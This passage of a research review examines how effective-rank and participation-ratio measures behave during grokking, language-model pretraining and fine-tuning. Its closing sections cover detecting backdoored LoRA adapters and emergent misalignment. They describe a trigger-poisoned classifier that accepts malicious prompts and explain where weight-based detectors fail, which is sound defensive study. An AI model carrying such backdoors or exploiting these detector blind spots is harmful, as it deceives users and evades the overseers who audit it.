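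The transformer's output count fell during the transition. About 3,000 steps before the onset, each of four weight matrices needed 27 to 53 directions on average. At the onset they needed 11 to 17, and by the end of training 8 to 13. In the runs that never generalized, they still needed 23 to 83. The embedding's final count of about eight matches the known algorithm, which requires a sine and a cosine direction for each of the embedding's four or so frequencies.

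Mehendale and Chopra compared this narrowing with two losses devised by Nanda and colleagues to see which part of the change it reflects. One loss keeps only the main frequencies in the output scores, so it falls as the general solution forms. The other removes those frequencies, so it rises as the network loses the components that memorize. The table gives average times relative to the onset.

| Event in the transformer | Steps from onset |
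|---|---|
| Loss with only the main frequencies is halfway down | −1,966 |
| Effective rank of the input matrix starts its later fall | −1,888 |
| Loss without the main frequencies is halfway up | −1,026 |
| Output counts of three of the four matrices are halfway down | −957 to −741 |
| Accuracy on new sums reaches 95 percent | 0 |
| Effective rank of the input matrix falls fastest | +905 |

The output count fell at about the time the network lost its memorizing components, roughly 1,000 steps after the general solution was half formed. A dimension count may therefore miss the formation of a new mechanism if the old one still occupies many directions. In a language model, where nobody knows which frequencies or features to isolate, the count alone could not show whether an old mechanism had disappeared or a new one had formed.

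### A rank fall that depends on the optimizer

The MLP's effective rank fell by about 10 percent late in training, but by only 1 percent in the networks with shuffled answers, which served as a negative control. This difference makes the fall look like a delayed sign of generalization. Mehendale and Chopra traced the size of the fall to an optimizer setting.

AdamW divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. It adds a tiny constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to avoid dividing by zero. Late in the MLP's training, most gradients were smaller than ε, so AdamW was in effect dividing by ε alone. It then behaved like ordinary gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of

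0.001 / 10⁻⁸ = 100,000

Such a high rate let a tiny remaining gradient keep enlarging the strongest directions. To confirm this, they continued three of the MLPs from step 20,000 to step 100,000, either with different values of ε or with gradient descent instead. The effective rank started at 115.1.

| Effective learning rate | Final effective rank, AdamW | Final effective rank, gradient descent |
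|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 117.8 | 117.8 |
| 10,000 | 114.8 | 114.6 |
| 100,000 | 104.8 | 108.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 94.7 | training failed |

Adding momentum to gradient descent at a rate of 100,000 gave 103.8, close to AdamW's result. Every run that did not fail kept 100 percent test accuracy. A constant meant only to prevent division by zero therefore determined whether the effective rank rose slightly or fell by almost a fifth. The late fall also depended on weight decay, averaging 15 percent without it and 0.5 percent with ten times the usual amount.

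Measures that square the singular values are more sensitive to this growth. Based on the sizes that Mehendale and Chopra report, the stable rank of the matrix fell 45 percent between steps 20,000 and 100,000, from about 43 to 24, while the effective rank fell 9 percent. The participation ratio (PR) also squares the singular values, so it would probably fall by more than the effective rank. A researcher who saw such a drop in a model with flat loss might infer a major reorganization, when the network had mostly enlarged directions it was already using.

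### Controls that differ in other ways

Negative controls are most useful when they differ from the main runs only in whether they generalize. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) studies the path that a network's weights take during training on two language-like tasks, SCAN and Dyck. In runs that grokked, a single direction accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the variance along the path, compared with 15 to 30 percent in runs that did not. But the runs that grokked used weight decay and the controls did not, which may explain part of the difference. Weights that only shrink toward zero move along a straight line, so a single direction accounts for all the variance along their path.

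A control can also show that a measure responds to the wrong kind of structure. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks an entropy that falls as a network's representation concentrates in fewer directions. Before grokking, this entropy fell as the representation's alignment with Fourier waves rose, with an average correlation of −0.82 over five transformer runs. In an MLP control, the entropy fell without grokking, and Fourier alignment was only about 0.05 at the end. The MLP's representation had concentrated, but not in the waves that solve the task. Only the alignment measure distinguished the MLP from the transformers, and it requires knowing the solution.

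### The same features, encoded differently

*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) made a more closely matched comparison by multiplying a network's initial weights by a constant while keeping the data, architecture and regularization the same. Large initial weights led to grokking, while small ones led to steady learning, in which test accuracy rises without a long delay. For addition modulo 113, the average Fourier IPR was 0.43 in the networks that grokked and 0.53 in those that learned steadily. Both kinds had neurons that mostly used a single frequency, so the IPR correctly indicated that they had learned the same features.

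The networks could still differ greatly in how many weights they needed. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted a growing fraction of the smallest weights in each layer and plotted accuracy against the fraction deleted. If A is the area under this curve, their compressibility score is 1/(1 − A). A network whose accuracy stays perfect until 80 percent of its weights are deleted, then drops to zero, scores 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, while one that lasts until 95 percent scores 20.

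Grokked networks all had similar scores, but some steadily trained ones were much more compressible. In the most extreme case, which used stronger weight decay, deleting 95 percent of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5 percent. This advantage depended on the training settings and disappeared when the batch size, the number of examples per update, increased from 64 to 200.

The IPR did reflect some of the difference. More compressible networks tended to have lower IPRs, and in the most extreme case the average fell almost tenfold. Manning-Coe and colleagues interpret this as the Fourier representation breaking down. Alternatively, most neurons may have shrunk to negligible size while a few still carried clean waves. The average counts a neuron with tiny random weights as much as one that drives the output, so either explanation could produce the drop. Plotting each neuron's IPR against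 the size of its weights would help distinguish them.

During grokking on modular addition, compressibility also changed after the networks had generalized. It peaked just after the transition, 67 percent above its final level, then declined as the IPR kept rising. The weights were becoming more periodic but harder to prune. Both changes can happen together because a cosine is concentrated on one frequency but spread over nearly all the input numbers, and pruning deletes weights for individual numbers.

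Manning-Coe and colleagues' other task shows that grokking does not always involve hidden progress. They trained networks to tell ordered from disordered snapshots of the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which each site of a 16 × 16 grid points up or down. The most useful feature was the energy, which depends on how many neighboring sites point in opposite directions. There was no Fourier solution to look for, so they tracked this feature by correlating the neurons' activity with the energy of each snapshot.

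During the long delay before test accuracy rose, the correlations with energy and with two measures of magnetization stayed roughly constant in every layer. Over the same period, the weights moved almost directly toward zero, as they would if weight decay were causing most of the movement. It was therefore probably correct to infer from the constant correlations that the network was not gradually building a hidden solution. But the researchers checked only these features, so they could have missed a change in another.

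## What the measures show in language models

Unlike modular addition, language modeling has no known solution to look for in the weights. Researchers therefore have to judge a change in dimension by what accompanies it, such as a change in test scores or in the text the model generates.

### Phases during pretraining

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed this stage in two model families with public checkpoints, Pythia (160 million to 12 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion). At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and kept the last layer's activation vector for only the last token of each passage, which kept the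 giant first-token vectors out of the table. From the covariance eigenvalues they computed RankMe, which is another name for the exponential of the entropy (the order-1 count).

The loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe fell, rose and fell again. RankMe first fell rapidly, while the learning rate was still increasing. At step 1,000, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model still produced repetitive text unrelated to its context. RankMe then grew two- to threefold, and later declined as the variance became concentrated in the leading directions. The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers and persisted when Li and colleagues changed the number of passages, their length or the dataset.

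To find out what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions on trivia questions with those of a simple lookup model. The lookup model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text and predicts whatever usually followed it there. In 89 percent of cases this run was at most five tokens long, so agreement with the lookup model indicates reliance on short-range patterns. Agreement peaked late in the expansion, then leveled off or fell slightly. Most of the improvement in trivia accuracy came afterward, while RankMe was falling. Li and colleagues infer that the models first learned short-range statistics and later learned to use longer context.

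Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found a similar drop, recovery and late decline across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, from step 0 to step 143,000. They used the participation ratio (PR) to measure a different kind of variation, that among the tokens of a single document. For each of 96 books, papers and government reports, they subtracted the document's average vector from its token vectors and computed the PR of what remained. They excluded the first 16 tokens and any token with an unusually long vector, and took medians over documents and over the deeper half of the layers.

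Li and colleagues use RankMe to measure how the last tokens of different texts differ, while Song and colleagues use PR to measure how tokens within one text differ. Their agreement makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one way of building the table. It is weaker evidence that the pattern is universal, because both studies include Pythia-1.4B.

Song and colleagues also measured how far each document's average vector lay from the average of the other documents, relative to the variation within the document. They plotted this distance against PR, layer by layer. Eight trained models from five other families all ended in a small region of the plot, with a typical PR of 117, although their activation vectors had from 1,536 to 5,120 components. Of 156 networks with random weights in their layers, only eight ended mostly in that region. The rest drifted toward a very low PR or toward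 noise.

Between steps 256 and 512, the deeper layers of Pythia-1.4B entered the region. But they had also been there at step 0, before any training, so a PR in the normal range does not show that a network has learned anything. Changes in the two measures from layer to layer were more informative. In random networks, each layer's change partly continued the previous layer's, with a coefficient of 0.29, while in trained models the coefficient was about zero. In Pythia-1.4B, it dropped to near zero, also between steps 256 and 512.

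### What could produce the phases

RankMe has turning points that the loss curve lacks, which makes it useful for dividing training into stages. However, the loss fell throughout, so the phases are not hidden reorganization in this report's sense. The late improvement was also visible in an ordinary trivia test.

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a simpler model, a linear network that sorts inputs into classes. It learned to separate the common classes first. When it began to separate the rare ones, it reused directions it already had, so the strongest direction grew faster than the next and RankMe fell. RankMe did not fall late in training when all classes were equally common, when the activation vector had nearly as many components as there were classes, or when squared error replaced the usual cross-entropy loss. Language models meet the conditions for the fall because some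 words are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the activation vector.

The linear network had no context to learn from, yet its RankMe still rose and fell. So the final phase in a language model is not by itself evidence that the model has begun to use long-range context. A useful negative control would be a language model trained on text with the words shuffled. Shuffling would preserve word frequencies but leave almost no context to use. If RankMe followed the same course, the phases would mostly reflect word frequencies.

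Li and colleagues also correlated RankMe with accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Within each model, the correlation across checkpoints was between −0.62 and −0.89. But accuracy rises over most of training, so almost any measure that falls over the same period will correlate negatively with it. Successive checkpoints of one run are also far from independent, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

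Another of their experiments raises a problem for PR in particular. They deleted principal directions from the last layer and retested the models on SciQ, where guessing gives 25 percent accuracy.

| Directions kept | Pythia-1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.8% | 97.0% |
| All except the top 10 | 84.9% | 96.6% |
| All except the top 50 | 83.5% | 97.0% |
| Only the top 50 | 31.8% | 30.8% |
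| Only the top 10 | 22.5% | 15.5% |

The models could answer the questions without the highest-variance directions, but could barely answer them with those directions alone. PR gives these directions the most weight, which is one reason to prefer RankMe here.

Averaging tokens can also create a false collapse in effective rank. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, trained small networks on artificial sequences that tend to stay in the same few states for a long time. Effective rank appeared to shrink 6.5-fold from the first layer to the last when they averaged the tokens of each sequence before measuring it, but did not shrink when they kept every token separate.

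### 108 models with different training settings

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small OLMo-style models, with 18 versions at each of six sizes from 4 to 75 million parameters. The versions differed in the amount of text (8 to 128 billion tokens), batch size, weight decay, learning rate and how far the learning rate fell by the end of training. A checkpoint study, by contrast, follows a few training runs, in which the step, the learning rate and the amount of text seen all change together.

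They mainly studied the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They computed its effective rank from the singular values, as Mehendale and Chopra do, and divided it by its highest possible value. Earlier work on Pythia had linked a low rank in this matrix to poor performance.

Models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 percent of the maximum. The table gives rank correlations between effective rank and loss across all 108 models, before and after adjusting for other differences between them. A negative value means a higher effective rank went with a lower loss.

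| Adjusted for | Unembedding matrix | Last-layer activations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Model size and amount of text, by linear regression | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Model size and amount of text, by a fitted scaling law | −0.72 | 0.73 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

Without adjustment, the two columns have opposite signs, so a high rank looks good when measured in the matrix and bad when measured in the activations. The two adjustments for size and text disagree, so it is unclear how much they explain. Once all the training settings are included, little remains in either column. (Another table in the paper gives −0.26 instead of −0.13 for the matrix, which is still weak.) Effective rank also did not help predict the loss of models left out of the fit when their size, compute and amount of text were already known.

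The training settings strongly affected the rank. As batch size grew, the rank rose, while the loss first improved and then got worse. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches the common tokens dominate the updates and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, but the smallest models had their best loss with weak decay. Letting the learning rate fall only to 10 percent of its peak gave a higher rank and a worse loss than letting it fall further.

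The relationship may be stronger in larger models. After accounting for training settings, the correlation was 0.02 for the smallest size and −0.48 for the largest, the only size at which it was statistically significant. Each figure comes from only 18 models, and even the largest models had about a hundredth as many parameters as OLMo-2 7B.

### Collapse with and without harm

Small Pythia models get worse near the end of training, and earlier studies attributed this to a collapse in the rank of the unembedding matrix. In Pythia-14M, the loss rises just as the effective rank drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this explanation by training an OLMo model with the same configuration, except that its attention and feed-forward steps ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither the loss nor the rank deteriorated. They then trained this model on less text with a smaller batch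 size. Its effective rank became very low, but its loss did not rise.

Low rank is therefore not enough to cause the deterioration. The speed of the fall might matter, since the rank dropped abruptly in Pythia-14M and gradually in the OLMo model. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the parallel design contributes to the problem, but they have not tested this separately.

In another experiment, rank did reveal a weakness that was not visible in the loss. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, had a good loss but an extremely low effective rank. Their performance fell severely when Kulkarni and colleagues quantized them (rounded their weights to save memory), while models with a high rank mostly kept their performance. Across all 108 models, the correlation between rank and post-quantization loss was only −0.21 after controlling for training settings, so rank is useful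 as a warning mainly in extreme cases.

Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing ranks only between models with matched training settings. Oskin's eight small language models meet this condition because they differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. Five training runs converged and three failed. Perplexity is a form of the loss, and lower values are better. The legibility score measures how well a neuron's weights identify the inputs that drive it most strongly.

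| Measure | Five converged models | Three failed models |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.0–19.7 | 21.6–39.5 |
| PR in the early layers | 98–107 | 30–46 |
| Legibility score | 34–38 | 41–49 |

The failed models scored as easier to interpret. This may be because a collapsed layer distinguishes fewer inputs, which would make the strongest ones easier to guess. Someone who chose a model by its legibility score alone would have picked the worst of the eight. Oskin therefore always reports the score with PR, which shows whether a model is legible because it has lost much of its variety.

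The gap in PR is unlikely to come from limited sampling, which would have narrowed it. But perplexity already separated the two groups, and Oskin used it to exclude the failed models before computing any legibility score. PR helped explain a misleading result here, but it did not reveal a failure that was not already evident from the loss.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to rank

Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific dataset, can raise or lower the effective rank. A detector of covert changes would have to distinguish them from these effects. Li and colleagues measured RankMe through three stages of fine-tuning in an 8-billion-parameter model. It rose while the model learned to imitate example answers and again while the model learned to prefer the better of two answers. It fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a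 program verified as correct.

The model's behavior also changed as RankMe fell. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did better than before on competition math problems when given 16 attempts at each, but worse when given 256. It seems to have become more reliable at the solutions it already favored and less likely to find unusual ones. A single sequence of training stages is not enough to establish whether such a loss of variety always lowers RankMe.

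Whether a change is visible can depend on the choice of inputs. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model on time series and computed the effective rank of its activations at every checkpoint. The average over 28 layers fell only moderately when the inputs were time series but collapsed when they were text, which they take as a sign that the model was forgetting language. The average also concealed that early and late layers lost rank during fine-tuning while middle layers gained it.

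Someone who monitored the model only on its new task would have missed most of the damage. Text was the obvious other kind of input to check in this case, but the inputs that would reveal a covert change are usually unknown.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word. A PR computed from ordinary text would almost certainly miss it. Suppose a layer's activations have a variance of 1 along each of 100 directions, so that PR is 100. The trigger shifts them by 10 units along a new direction, which is as large as their typical distance from the mean. If one text in 1,000 contains the trigger, the variance along the new direction is 0.001 × 0.999 × 10² ≈ 0.1, and

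PR = 100.1² / (100 × 1² + 0.1²) ≈ 100.2

If half of the texts contained the trigger, the new variance would be 25 and PR would fall to about 22. The drop would be easy to see, but only for someone who already knew the trigger.

Measuring the weights doesn't require finding the right inputs. Many people fine-tune with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The added matrices, called an adapter, are small enough to share online. If the inner dimension of the product is 16, the update to each weight matrix has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so its effective rank is between 1 and 16.

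Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tested whether backdoored adapters have more concentrated singular values. For each of three language models, they trained a detector on 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. Each backdoored adapter had one of two triggers and was trained with 1, 3 or 5 percent of its examples poisoned. Each detector combined five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, and none made any errors.

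One of the five statistics was the entropy of the normalized singular values, which is the logarithm of effective rank. The table shows how well this entropy and three of the other statistics each separated backdoored from benign training adapters on its own, averaged over the four matrices. The score, AUC, is the chance that a statistic ranks a random backdoored adapter and a random benign one in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

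| Statistic | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the singular values | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Largest singular value's share of the sum | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Overall size of the update | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Kurtosis of the update's entries | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Effective rank therefore gives some information about these backdoors, but on its own it would put about a fifth to a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also decided whether a low or a high value was suspicious in each comparison after seeing the labels, because this can change from model to model. A user with a new model would need labeled examples to make the same decision.

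The combined detector's perfect result also has limits. It raised no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, and even a 1 percent rate would mean 1,000 false alarms among 100,000 benign adapters. The test adapters used the same two triggers as the training set, and the attackers did not try to evade the detector, so the result does not show that it would recognize a new kind of attack or one designed to avoid detection.

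Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, used LoRA adapters to turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier for malicious prompts. Adding 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones made the classifier accept every malicious prompt that began with the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed around 95 percent, so standard accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem.

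Lelle's candidate statistics included the PR of the weight update, but the statistic that separated all the backdoored adapters from the clean ones measured how much the update's size varied between the model's matrices. PR ignores overall size, so it would miss this difference. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the AUC of the successful statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. Differences between random seeds had become larger than the effect of the backdoor. That test included only four clean adapters, so the exact figures are uncertain.

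Even on the smaller model, the threshold depended on the adapter's inner dimension. A threshold set for dimension 16 missed every backdoored adapter at dimension 8 and flagged every clean one at dimension 32. But a behavioral detector, which added various phrases to prompts and checked whether the classifier's answers changed, worked on the larger model without adjustment.

Another approach compares a suspect model with a reference model instead of reducing each to a single number. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an audit that fine-tunes a reference model for each suspect model and looks for inputs on which their activations diverge. The audit examines activations at the last token of the prompt, so it could miss behavior that emerges only as the model writes its answer.

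### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that results from narrow training, for example on insecure computer code. No published experiment appears to have tracked PR or effective rank while a model developed it. Nor does any appear to have tracked these measures in a model's activations while it was being trained to have a backdoor, since the studies above measured the weights of finished adapters. There is therefore little evidence that these measures can detect backdoors, and apparently none that they can detect emergent misalignment.

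PR would probably also miss some cases of emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, it could change the model's behavior everywhere, but centering would remove the shift and leave PR unchanged. Researchers have mostly looked for particular directions instead. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared how fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts. The two shifts were moderately to highly similar, and tended to be more similar where the two sets of prompts already occupied similar directions. They used random vectors to control for this overlap.

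*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses experiments on a direction linked to a misaligned persona. In a 32-billion-parameter model, removing this direction from the activations cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, while removing a random direction had no such effect. But in a 7-billion-parameter model, steering the activations away from the persona direction during training raised the rate from about 24 to 51 percent, while a random push of the same size lowered it. Removing the direction also lowered misalignment when the data and fine-tuning method were the same as in the steering experiment, so the training data does not explain the difference. The two experiments differed in model size and intervention, and the steering experiment used only one random seed per condition.
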